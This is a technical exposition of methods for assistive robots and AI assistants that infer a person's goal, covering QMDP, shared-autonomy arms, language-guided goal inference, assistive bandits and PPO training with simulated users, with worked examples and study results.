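A person steering a robot arm with a joystick expects it to respond at once. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a controller that runs 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each decision. Exact planning is infeasible at that speed, so practitioners keep the Bayes update, which takes little compute, and simplify the planning that follows it.

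### Planning as if the answer comes next

The usual simplification is *QMDP*, also called *hindsight optimization*. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, credit it to Littman and colleagues (1995). For each value of θ, the robot solves the ordinary MDP it would face if it knew θ. This gives $Q_\theta(s, a^R)$, the expected return from taking action $a^R$ now and then acting optimally with θ known. The robot averages these values over its belief and takes the action with the highest average:

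$$a^* = \arg\max_{a^R} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s, a^R)$$

The robot can often compute the values of $Q_\theta$ before it interacts with anyone. With 20 goals and 5 actions, each decision then takes 100 multiplications. A robot using this formula accounts for its current uncertainty but acts as if it will vanish after the next step.

That assumption does no harm when evidence arrives without the robot having to seek it. Suppose a robot hand starts two squares short of a cup and a canteen, with the cup one square to the left and the canteen one square to the right. Each move costs 1, and the robot gives each object a probability of one half of being the one the person wants. Moving forward leaves two more moves to either object, for a total cost of 3. Moving left also leads to a total of 3 if she wants the cup, but 5 if she wants the canteen, for an average of 4. QMDP therefore moves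 forward. As the hand moves, she pushes the joystick left or right. If her input reveals the target within the first two moves, the total cost is 3, the same as for a robot that knew the target from the start.

QMDP can fail badly when the robot has to give up immediate reward to learn. In the breakfast week, the person makes her preferred drink on 80% of mornings. If making a drink carries a penalty of 0.4 instead of 0.1, a morning when the robot leaves the drink to her is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average. On Monday, serving a guess is worth 0.5, but the robot learns nothing from it.

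| On Monday the robot | Reward on Monday | QMDP's estimate for the week | Best achievable total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves a guess | 0.5 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| Leaves it to her | 0.4 | 4.4 | **3.6** |

Both QMDP estimates include 4 points for Tuesday to Friday, because the formula assumes the robot will know her preference by then whatever it does on Monday. So the robot guesses which drink to serve. On Tuesday its belief is still 0.5, so it guesses again for the same reason. It earns 2.5 points over the week, compared with 3.6 for a robot that watches on Monday and serves the same drink from Tuesday on.

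With the original cost of 0.1, QMDP does leave Monday to her, but only because 0.7 is more than 0.5. On Tuesday it stops watching, one cup earlier than the best plan, and ends the week with 3.9 instead of 4.06. The loss is small here because the first observation comes from an action that was worth taking anyway.

### A short-sighted rule with a guarantee

Fern and colleagues study a restricted problem in which the person accepts any offer that suits her and ignores the rest. They prove that a *myopic* rule, which considers only the next step, does nearly as well in this problem as knowing the goal. The robot keeps a list of the goals that are consistent with everything the person has done, and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by the prior.

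Each time the person refuses an offer and does something else, the robot can rule out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals with at least half of that probability, her refusal rules them out. If it suited goals with less than half, so did her own action, because the robot had offered the action most likely to suit her goal. The robot then rules out every goal that her action doesn't suit. With 16 equally likely goals, the robot can therefore make at most four wrong offers, however long the task is.

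When the prior is uneven, the expected number of wrong offers is at most the prior's *entropy*. Entropy measures uncertainty; it is 4 bits for 16 equally likely goals and falls towards zero as one goal becomes almost certain. Fern and colleagues also construct problems in which every assistant, however far ahead it plans, makes on average at least half the number of wrong offers allowed by the bound for equally likely goals.

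### Doors, dishes and folders

For more complicated problems, Fern and colleagues use two approximations, QMDP and *policy rollout*. Rollout assumes that the robot will help once, now, and the person will then finish alone. The robot runs several simulations of her finishing the task and averages the cost. Both methods start from a model of the person in which she usually chooses good actions, and the robot can refine this model after each episode.

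Twelve computer science graduate students played two games with these assistants. The first is the door-opening task from the previous section, played on a seven-by-seven grid where a door must be opened before entering each square. The assistant can open one door after each of the player's actions. In the second game, the player cooks one of eight dishes, and the assistant can fetch ingredients, mix and heat, but not pour. Fern and colleagues compared the number of actions each player took with the fewest needed without an assistant.

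| Game | Method | Fewest actions without help | Player's actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | QMDP | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doors | Rollout | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Kitchen | QMDP | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Kitchen | Rollout | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

In the door game, an assistant that opened doors at random would save 25%, and one that knew the goal would save 78%. Rollout's saving is a little over halfway between the two. The baseline is calculated for a flawless player, not measured from people playing unassisted, so the figures probably understate the saving for real players, who take detours.

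Fern and colleagues noticed that QMDP in the kitchen tended to wait until one dish was much more likely than the rest, while rollout helped earlier. One would expect this difference from the two methods' assumptions. QMDP assumes that the robot will know the dish after the next step, so waiting seems to lose little, whereas rollout assumes that the robot will help only once and so has no reason to wait.

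In simulations with players based on the real players' habits, looking three steps ahead raised the saving in the door game from 54% to 62%, but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen, deeper planning raised the saving only from 64% to 65%, and increased the time per decision from a hundredth of a second to about a second.

The third test used 810 logged requests to open or save a file in one of 226 folders. The assistant suggests three folders and revises its suggestions whenever the user clicks on something else. The Windows default took 2.6 clicks per request. An existing program, which makes one prediction and considers only folders near those the user has visited before, took 1.37, and Fern and colleagues' assistant took 1.23. Part of the improvement over the existing program comes from considering every folder. Revising the suggestions, which is the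 part that depends on updating a belief, saved between 0.03 and 0.08 clicks. The user was simulated too, and always took a suggestion that shortened her path.

### An arm that helps before it knows the target

In *shared autonomy*, a person and a program control the same robot. Earlier systems usually predicted the person's most likely goal and blended her commands with movements towards it, giving the program more weight as the prediction became more certain. On a crowded table, the prediction may stay uncertain until the hand has almost reached the object, when there is little left to help with. Javdani and colleagues use QMDP to help with all the possible goals at once, as in the example of the cup and the canteen.

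In the human model, the probability of a sequence of joystick commands falls exponentially as its cost for a given goal rises. The robot applies Bayes' rule only to the person's commands, not to the arm's path. That path depends partly on the robot's own help, so treating it as evidence would make the robot steadily more confident in whatever it already believed.

To estimate the cost of reaching each object, the robot assumes that the user lets go of the joystick and it finishes the task alone. This assumption is false, but it makes the cost easy to calculate, and errors in the human model then affect only the belief. If an object has several possible grasps, such as a ball with 16, the robot uses the cost of the best one. The robot also incurs a penalty for departing from the user's command, equal to the squared difference between its movement and the one she asked for.

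Javdani and colleagues compared QMDP with predict-then-blend, using the same goal predictor for both. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. Half of them used QMDP first. Participants finished significantly faster with QMDP (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021).

But participants didn't like QMDP more than the blend. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferring the blend) to 7 (preferring QMDP). This was not significantly different from neutral, though with ten people only a large difference would have been significant. Participants felt less in control with QMDP, and one who found it faster still disliked the sense that it had a mind of its own. Some of those who preferred QMDP had learned to let the arm move mostly by itself and only nudged it towards the right object.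 People who preferred the blend often pushed against the arm. The human model fits neither group well, because it assumes that people give commands as if the robot weren't helping.

The longer version by Javdani and colleagues adds two larger studies, one on feeding, with 22 participants in the analysis, and one on gift-wrapping, with 26. In the gift-wrapping study, the robot works alongside the person instead of under her control, and it needs to know her goal partly so that it can keep out of her way. Participants collided with the robot less often when it used hindsight optimization, but the task took longer overall. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that the method never acts to gather information and does poorly in tasks that require this.

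### Listening as well as watching

People often tell a helper what they want, but seldom completely. Someone who asks "Can you pass me the red key?" in a room with three red keys expects the listener to infer which one from her actions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant called CLIPS that combines evidence from a person's words and actions in a single posterior.

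CLIPS models the person as someone who plans for herself and the robot together, carries out her own part, and says some of the robot's part aloud. For each possible goal, it computes a joint plan and lists the commands she might give to convey it. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to phrase each command in the words she used. The likelihood of a goal is the probability of her words times the probability of her actions. CLIPS leaves its own actions out of this calculation for much the same reason that Javdani's robot ignores the path of the arm. If it treated its own idleness as part of her plan, it might conclude that she wants something she can get without help.

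CLIPS then chooses actions using QMDP. In one problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so CLIPS unlocks that one without having to determine which gem she wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and four gems, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal, and the length of the resulting plan, relative to CLIPS.

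| Evidence | Puzzles: true goal | Puzzles: plan length | Household: true goal | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

A hundred people in the United States each watched 15 of the puzzles and judged which gem the person wanted and how the robot should help. Their average answers correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for the help, which is good evidence that CLIPS's judgments of such scenes are much like people's. It is less clear whether CLIPS is useful to the person it helps, because none of the hundred received any help. The plan lengths come from a simulated partner that follows a joint plan towards the true goal, so it behaves much as CLIPS predicts. CLIPS also stopped updating its belief once it had received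 the instructions, so the tests don't show how well it recovers from an early mistake.

### People who turn down good advice

A robot that only gives advice needs to predict what the person will do with it. De Peuter and Kaski (2023) study this problem in *zero-shot assistance*, where the assistant has no earlier data about the person it helps. Their assistant makes suggestions, and the person makes the final decision. Her biases may lead her to reject a good suggestion, so the assistant infers them along with her reward and plans its advice around both. In this report's terms, the hidden state contains θ and parameters that describe how she departs from acting well on θ.

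*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a small example of why this matters. A person first chooses left or right. Going left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. Without help, she takes the safe 0.5. If she reached the second choice, she would pick at random.

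The best solution to the task is to go right twice, so an assistant that ignores her habits suggests that. Suppose she follows each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her expected reward is then

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha^2$$

The first term covers the times she ignores the first suggestion and takes the 0.5. The second term covers the times she follows both suggestions. If she follows the first suggestion and ignores the second, she picks at random and gets 0 on average. When α is 0.25, the total is about 0.44, which is less than she gets with no advice. The advice helps only if α is above 0.5. An assistant that knows α is below 0.5 should tell her to go left.

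Dieckow and Murena's assistant knows the task but has to learn α and the parameters of the person's own habits. After each of her actions, it updates a belief over both by Bayes' rule. She may do what it suggested because she listened or because she would have done it anyway, so the likelihood sums the probabilities of the two. To choose a suggestion, the assistant draws several sets of parameters from the belief and computes the best advice policy for each. It then picks one of these policies at random and makes the suggestion that policy recommends. It caches the policies so that it needn't solve the same problem again if it draws the same parameters later.

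Unlike QMDP, this method never considers an action that is second-best for every kind of person but good on average, because each cached policy proposes only its best action. QMDP can choose such an action because it averages values. Like QMDP, though, this method never makes a suggestion to see how the person responds, because each cached policy is the best one for a person whose parameters the assistant already knows.

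Tests of the assistant used simulated people in a grid world, each with a map of landmarks that attract or repel her on the way to a target. In a layout with strongly repellent areas, and with α at 0.3 or below, the assistant did significantly better than one that recommends the best solution to the task, and matched one that was given the person's true parameters. With a person who moved at random, it did about as well as the one that recommends the best solution. When the parameters given to an assistant were wrong, the most harmful error was overestimating how often the person follows advice.

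The design treats the person's dislike of a landmark as a bias that hinders her from reaching the target. But a real person may have a good reason to avoid a place, in which case the dislike belongs in her reward. Her behaviour may look the same either way, and the designer decides in advance which parameters count as reward and which as bias.

### Few goals and no questions

Every robot that helped real people in these studies chose from a short list of goals that its designers had written, such as three objects on a table or eight recipes. With lists this short, a posterior and a short-sighted planner are enough to save people a good deal of effort. The folder test suggests that the approach can also handle a few hundred goals, at least when the user is simulated and nearly optimal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect their own method, which goes through every combination of goal, plan and command,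 to break down when there are many more. They suggest sampling the likely combinations instead.

The tasks also suit QMDP because people reveal what they want simply by doing them. Nobody tested a robot that could ask questions, so it's hard to say how much the short-sighted planners lose with real people. Javdani and colleagues consider not asking an advantage, since they think a robot that keeps consulting people would frustrate them. Fern and colleagues believe a little look-ahead would be enough to handle questions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose planning over future beliefs so that an assistant can ask when it is uncertain.

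It is also unclear how they would compare with a network trained on simulated people. These studies compared them with other predictors, other planners and simpler ways of blending control, but not with a policy that had learned in simulation when to help and when to wait.

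## Learning a policy from simulated people

The case for training a policy is strongest when the person is still finding out what she likes. Her choices then depend on what she has experienced as well as on θ, so a robot that tracks beliefs needs a belief about her beliefs. This is manageable in the tea-and-coffee example because she learns her preferences fully from one taste of either drink, but most preferences take longer to learn.

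Chan and colleagues study a person who chooses among four options for 50 rounds. In each round an option pays either 1 or nothing, and θ consists of the four payout probabilities, which she doesn't know at the start. The robot sees which option she wants and carries one out, but never sees whether that option paid. After they have tried each option 12 times, each may have paid anywhere from 0 to 12 times, so she could remember any of 13^4 = 28,561 records. The robot's belief assigns a probability to each record, and each record gives her a different belief about θ. A computer could update that many probabilities between rounds, but planning with them is much harder because the planner has to work out how all of them would change after everything she and the robot might do.

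*Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012) proposes modeling the human teacher explicitly, as a separate agent inside the robot's state space. Chan initially wanted to compute the best robot policy, but he has since explained that the POMDP solvers of 2017 scaled too poorly to handle beliefs about another belief. So he put the whole problem into a simulator and trained a recurrent network on it.

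A simulator avoids the difficulty because it runs one person at a time, with a known θ and a known record of payouts, and only has to produce her next choice. Simulating that choice takes the same computation whether the robot is unsure between two records or among 28,561. Training also scores the robot on the whole interaction, so the network can learn to give up reward now for information that increases reward later, which QMDP cannot do.

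### The policy gradient

Let $w$ be the weights of the network and $\pi_w(a^R_t \mid h_t)$ the probability it gives to the robot's action after history $h_t$. Training looks for the weights with the highest expected return over people drawn from the prior $p(\theta)$:

$$J(w) = \sum_\theta p(\theta) \sum_\tau P_w(\tau \mid \theta)\, G(\tau, \theta)$$

Here τ is a *trajectory*, the complete record of one interaction, and $G$ is its total reward. The probability of a trajectory is a product over steps:

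$$P_w(\tau \mid \theta) = P(s_0) \prod_t \pi_w(a^R_t \mid h_t)\; \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)$$

If the person has a memory, her factor depends on that memory too, but it still doesn't contain $w$.

The training program needs the gradient of $J$, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. It can't sum over every trajectory, but the identity $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$ turns the gradient into an average that it can estimate by sampling. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and only the robot's own factors depend on $w$, so the gradients of all the others are zero:

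$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p,\ \tau}\Big[ \sum_t \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a^R_t \mid h_t)\; G_t \Big]$$

$G_t$ is the reward from step $t$ onwards. It can replace the total because an action cannot change the rewards that came before it.

The human model remains in Bayes' rule after the robot's policy cancels, but it drops out of the formula here and has influence only through the simulated people's behaviour. In the breakfast example, suppose the simulator draws 200 people, half of whom prefer tea. They all know their preference and follow it on 80% of mornings. On Monday they make their own drinks, and about 80 tea-lovers and 20 coffee-lovers make tea. On Tuesday an untrained network serves each of these 100 people tea or coffee with equal probability.

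Let the probability of serving tea after seeing tea be $1/(1+e^{-w})$, with $w$ starting at 0. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 when the network serves tea and −0.5 when it serves coffee. Multiplying this gradient by the reward gives each group's contribution.

| Person | Network serves | Number of people | Reward each | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea | Tea | 40 | 1 | +20 |
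| Prefers tea | Coffee | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefers coffee | Tea | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefers coffee | Coffee | 10 | 1 | −5 |

The total is +15, or 0.15 per person, so the update makes the network more likely to serve tea after a person makes tea. After enough updates, it almost always serves the drink the person made. The 80% chance that a person who makes tea prefers it affects the updates through the number of people in each row, though the program never calculates that probability.

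The program can score these breakfasts because it drew each person's θ itself. A robot in a real kitchen doesn't know the person's θ, so it can't score the breakfasts it makes, but it doesn't need to because training is over. A real person's behaviour changes the network's memory but not its weights, so her enjoyment or disappointment can't correct what the network learned in simulation.

The gradient also gives credit for gathering information, since $G_t$ on Monday includes the rewards from Tuesday to Friday. This credit appears only once the network starts to use what it observes. In the version of the breakfast week where making a drink carries a penalty of 0.4, a network that ignores her cups earns 0.5 on average by guessing and 0.4 by watching. Early training therefore discourages watching, even though the best plan starts with watching. The network has to learn to copy her cups before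 training stops it from watching them.

### Memory, baselines and clipping

A history grows with every step, whereas an ordinary network takes an input of fixed size. A *recurrent* network instead keeps a memory $m_t$, a list of numbers that it updates after each observation $x_t$:

$$m_t = f_w(m_{t-1}, x_t)$$

It computes the action probabilities from $m_t$. In Chan and colleagues' work, $x_t$ consists of the robot's last action and the person's latest choice.

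To teach the policy what to remember, training has to trace the effect of an early memory on a late reward through every memory update in between. Over 49 updates, an effect that shrinks by 10% each time falls to less than 1% of its original size, and one that grows by 10% each time becomes more than a hundred times larger. Chan and colleagues limit this problem with *gated recurrent units*, which compute how much of each number in the memory to keep at each update, so a number can stay almost unchanged through many updates.

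They take the overall method from *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), whose title refers to one reinforcement learning algorithm learning another. The slow algorithm learns the fast one by adjusting the network's weights over many problems sampled from a prior. The fast algorithm is the computation the network carries out in its memory during a single problem, and the memory is reset before the next problem. The RL² network receives the reward for each of its actions as an input, whereas Chan's robot never sees a reward and has to rely on the person's choices.

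Sampled returns are noisy, because a good action can be followed by bad luck. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the return the robot would have got on average, from each $G_t$. This doesn't bias the gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the current action. The probabilities of all actions sum to 1 whatever the weights, so

$$\sum_a \pi_w(a \mid h_t)\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid h_t) = \nabla_w \sum_a \pi_w(a \mid h_t) = 0$$

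and multiplying by a constant leaves it at zero. In the breakfast example, a baseline of 0.5 leaves the average contribution at 0.15 but reduces its variance from 0.1025 to 0.04. The program then needs only about 40% as many simulated people for an equally accurate gradient.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves that a baseline can depend on anything that happened before the action. This includes θ, even though the policy can't see it. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018) shows that giving the baseline extra information can reduce variance in partially observed tasks.

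In practice the baseline is a second network's estimate $V(h_t)$ of the return. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour. Chan and colleagues use the advantage estimator that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues recommend:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big[ R_{t+l} + \gamma V(h_{t+l+1}) - V(h_{t+l}) \big]$$

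With λ = 1, this is the observed return minus the baseline, which is noisy but doesn't rely on $V$ being accurate. With λ = 0, it uses one observed reward and estimates the rest of the return with $V$, which reduces the noise but biases the gradient if $V$ is wrong. Between these values, a higher λ reduces the bias but adds noise.

Simulating people takes time, so it is tempting to update the weights many times on the same batch of trajectories. But the formula for the gradient holds only for the policy that produced the batch, and repeated updates often change the policy so much that it gets worse. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to make repeated updates safer. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the new policy gives to the sampled action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. PPO maximises

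$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \min\big( \rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t \big) \Big]$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy took an action half the time. If the action did better than average, PPO's objective stops increasing once the action's probability rises above 0.6, and if it did worse, once the probability falls below 0.4. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the gradient that corrects mistakes. If an earlier update raised the probability of a bad action to 0.7, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes but doesn't prevent them, since an update for one history can also change the policy's behavior in others.

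Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2. Without clipping, it was −0.39, mainly because the policy did far worse than random on one task. PPO can also add an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping actions random, which may help the breakfast robot keep watching long enough to learn from what it sees.

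### The assistive bandit

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, someone repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose rewards are unknown. In each round of the assistive version, the person suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards they gave. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls that arm or another one. She then sees which arm the robot pulled and whether it gave a reward.

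Chan and colleagues train the robot by repeating three steps:

1. Draw 5,000 simulated people from the prior, which makes every payout probability between 0 and 1 equally likely for each arm.
2. Let each of them play 50 rounds with the current network. The simulated person follows a fixed rule for making suggestions, the network chooses which arm to pull, and the simulator draws the payout.
3. Use the payouts to estimate the policy gradient, and update the weights with PPO.

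After 100 iterations, the network has met half a million people and played 25 million rounds.

The best of four arms pays with probability 0.8 on average, so a robot that knew θ would earn 40 points over 50 rounds. Pulling arms at random would earn 25, for a regret of 15. Chan and colleagues trained a separate robot for each of six kinds of simulated person, then tested each robot with the kind it had trained on.

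| How the simulated person chooses | Change in reward with assistance |
|---|---|
| *Win-stay-lose-shift*: repeats the last arm if it paid, otherwise picks another at random | +3.75 |
| *Upper credible limit*: favours arms that could still turn out to be good, with some randomness | +2.43 |
| *Greedy with noise*: picks the arm with the best record, or a random arm 10% of the time | +2.13 |
| Knows θ: picks the best arm, or a random arm 10% of the time | +1.46 |
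| *Thompson sampling*: picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the payouts so far | +0.60 |
| *Gittins index*: follows a rule that is optimal for a bandit with endless, discounted rounds | −0.71 |

The robot helped all four learners that perform worse than the Gittins rule, and the gains were statistically significant. Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most. Assistance reduced its regret from a little over 7 to 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner.

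Training did not always find the best policy. The Gittins learner did 0.71 points worse with the trained robot, whereas a robot that simply pulled whichever arm she suggested would have left her result unchanged. Chan and colleagues attribute this loss, and the gap between 3.5 and 3.2, to their approximate optimisation.

Duan and colleagues had already found such a gap in ordinary bandits, where the network receives the payouts as input. With 10 arms and 100 rounds, their trained network earned 83.5 points and the Gittins rule earned 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 rounds, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins rule earned 463.7. They then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins rule, and it matched the rule's performance. So the network could represent a better policy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it. Larger assistance problems can be harder still, and PPO failed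 in the Minecraft building task of Laidlaw and colleagues.

Chan checked the trained policies for some of his early environments against a standard POMDP solver, which took hours to run, and confirmed that they were optimal. He now wishes the published paper had included more of these checks.

### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor way to learn alone because it never settles on an arm. Suppose one of two arms pays 80% of the time and the other pays 40%. A person following the rule switches whenever an arm fails to pay, so she stays with the better arm for five rounds on average and with the worse arm for about 1.7. She therefore spends a quarter of her time on the worse arm, however long she plays.

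The rule lets the robot reconstruct every payout from her suggestions. If she suggests the arm the robot just pulled, that arm paid out, and if she suggests a different one, it didn't. Because the robot decides which arm to pull, it can follow the best possible bandit strategy as if it saw the payouts itself. Chan and colleagues prove that some robot paired with this person achieves the lowest regret possible in the ordinary bandit. A person who used one arm to signal "paid" and another to signal "didn't pay" would be equally easy to help.

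A person who learns better may reveal less to the robot about the rewards she observes. If she has a long record of success with one arm, a single failure won't change what she suggests, so the robot can't tell from her suggestion whether the last pull produced a reward.

Chan and colleagues express this as a limit on how well any robot can do. *Mutual information* measures how much her suggestions reduce uncertainty about which arm is best. Let $j^*$ be the best of $N$ arms, and suppose that in round $t$ the robot pulls a different arm with probability at most $f(t)$. Then her suggestions up to that round must satisfy

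$$I(j^*;\, a^H_1, \dots, a^H_t) \ \ge\ (1 - f(t)) \log_2 N - 1$$

Identifying one arm out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, and the robot has no other source of information. With 1,024 arms, a robot that is right 90% of the time needs at least 8 of the 10 bits. The bound is much weaker with four arms, where the same robot needs at least 0.8 of the 2 bits. For a robot that is right half the time, the bound is zero, even though guessing among four arms is right only a quarter of the time.

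A robot must receive at least as much information as the bound requires to succeed, but receiving it doesn't guarantee success. Chan and colleagues therefore measured how much information the suggestions carried in the first five rounds for several kinds of simulated person, including more and less random versions of the same rules. People whose suggestions carried more information tended to have lower regret when assisted (correlation −0.82). Less random people were generally easier to help, because a robot can't tell a random suggestion from one that reflects what the person has learned.

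### Exploring, observing and exploiting

In another version of the game, the robot moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person pull one. It sees her choices only in the rounds it leaves to her, so it must give up its own pull to watch her, as in the breakfast week.

The trained robot typically went through three phases. First it pulled all the arms about equally often, which gave the person a good idea of how much reward each one gave. Then it watched her choose for a while. For the remaining rounds it pulled the arm it had identified as the best. This is the best plan from the tea-and-coffee example, but no one programmed the phases into the network. When Chan and colleagues trained a robot with people who already knew θ, it skipped the first phase, since those people had nothing to learn from it.

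The evidence for this pattern comes from reading sample games, but reward improved more broadly. Assistance reduced regret for win-stay-lose-shift, upper credible limit and greedy with noise, both in this version and in one where the person and the robot took turns. Win-stay-lose-shift was less attractive in these versions because the robot can no longer overrule a suggestion after learning from it. A person who switches to a bad arm to signal that the last one gave no reward also has to pull the bad arm.

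Chan now thinks the paper's setting may be too simple to be interesting, and that moving from his original, more general framework to bandits removed much of what made the problem worth studying. He would replace some of the theorems and experiments with a test on real human data. He also finds it obvious that an informative person can be easier to help than a skilled one, a result the paper calls surprising. He notes that the black-box training avoids the question of how to build a person's learning into a practical algorithm.

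This last criticism applies less to a designer who already has a good simulator and only wants a policy. But the simulators in the paper are a few lines of code each, and nobody knows how closely people follow any of these rules. The results above also depend on testing each robot with the kind of person it trained on, and a mismatch can turn a gain into a loss.

### Training the person as well

A designer can also train the simulated person's policy instead of writing it by hand. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) train two networks together, one as the person and one as the assistant. Only the person's network is given the goal, but both receive the same reward. The person's network can therefore learn to act in ways that reveal the goal, much as a person does in an assistance game, without anyone solving for the best pair of policies. After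 training, a human replaces the person's network.

The two players move around a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds. Collecting the right kind earns 1 and collecting the wrong kind loses 1. A game lasts ten steps, so the assistant has to work out the goal quickly. Both networks have a recurrent memory, and Woodward and colleagues train them with *Q-learning* instead of a policy gradient. Q-learning estimates the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

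| Team | Average reward | Average reward when each of the person's moves costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Person's network alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| With an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With the trained assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With an assistant that is told the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |

Without a memory, the assistant collected nothing when there was no penalty for moving. When moving was penalized, the trained assistant earned 3.2 of the team's 3.6 points, and it could learn the goal even from the person's decision to stay where she was.

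The networks also learned to exchange information without a channel designed for it. When each player could see only the neighbouring squares, the assistant followed the person until she did something that revealed the goal, then left to collect objects by itself. In a smaller task, Woodward and colleagues told the assistant the goal in half the games, so the person's network couldn't know whether the assistant needed help. When the assistant didn't know whether to collect an object, it moved into her view. She then took a step towards it if the answer was yes.

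Ten people unfamiliar with the research each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without, using images of the grid. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, a statistically significant difference. The network that simulated a person gained more from the assistant, going from 3.9 to 4.6. People gained less because the assistant went after the wrong objects throughout 12% of their games. In the remaining games, they averaged 4.7, about the same as the network.

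Woodward and colleagues attribute these errors to *co-adaptation*, in which two networks that train together develop habits that outsiders don't share. In one experiment, each pair always made the same first move, but its direction differed between training runs. They suggest training each assistant with a population of partners. Training with images was also unreliable, and 64% of runs failed even with the more stable of two designs.

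### Users played by language models

Recent systems use language models to simulate the person, which makes it possible to train assistants for tasks that involve conversation. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the use of simulated users to early work on dialogue policies. It explains that designers rely on them because reinforcement learning can take many trial interactions, and a simulated user supplies these without a person taking part in each one.

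In these systems, θ is the person's goal, but the reward often has no formula. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulated user assess each of the assistant's replies from her own point of view and uses these assessments as the reward. Small language models trained this way met more of the requirements in a standard test than models trained on a separate judge's verdicts, and training took less computation.

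Training can also use simulated users who are deliberately hard to understand. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system that rewrites precise requests as vague ones before the assistant sees them. The assistant learned to ask clarifying questions only when it needed to, which is how an explicit planner would behave if it calculated the value of information.

But a language model playing a person may be easier to help than a real person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant trained with a role-playing model may therefore see only a small part of what people do. *MIMESIS* (2026) tries to narrow this gap by training the simulated user on real conversations and people's reports of why they sent each message and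 how they reacted to the replies.

A robot that touches people also needs a simulation of their bodies. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated care tasks, includes preferences about how hard the robot presses, how fast it moves and how often it makes new contact. These could serve as θ, but both the robot and the simulated person observe them, so the robot doesn't have to infer them.

*Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) used simulated people to train a robot to help someone stand up, then tested it on a manikin. The robot's arms moved towards the right place under the manikin's shoulders but didn't reliably get high enough. The robot helped a human participant only after further training on five real demonstrations totalling about six and a half minutes.

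## Learning to predict the goal and to act separately

Planning is the part of belief tracking that takes the most computation, so a designer can keep the Bayes update and replace the planner with a trained network. *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach. At every step of a simulated interaction, the program computes the posterior, and the network chooses an action from the posterior and the visible state. A policy gradient trains the network on the resulting rewards. The network needs no memory because the belief already summarises the history.

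One of their motivating examples is a home robot that must infer what its user is trying to do, but they test the method on standard problems with other kinds of hidden state. In one of these, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the other, and −1 for listening, which gives an unreliable clue about where the tiger is.

| What the network receives | Return |
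|---|---|
| The full posterior | 17.9 |
| Only the likelier door | −9.8 |
| Only the latest clue | −19.9 |

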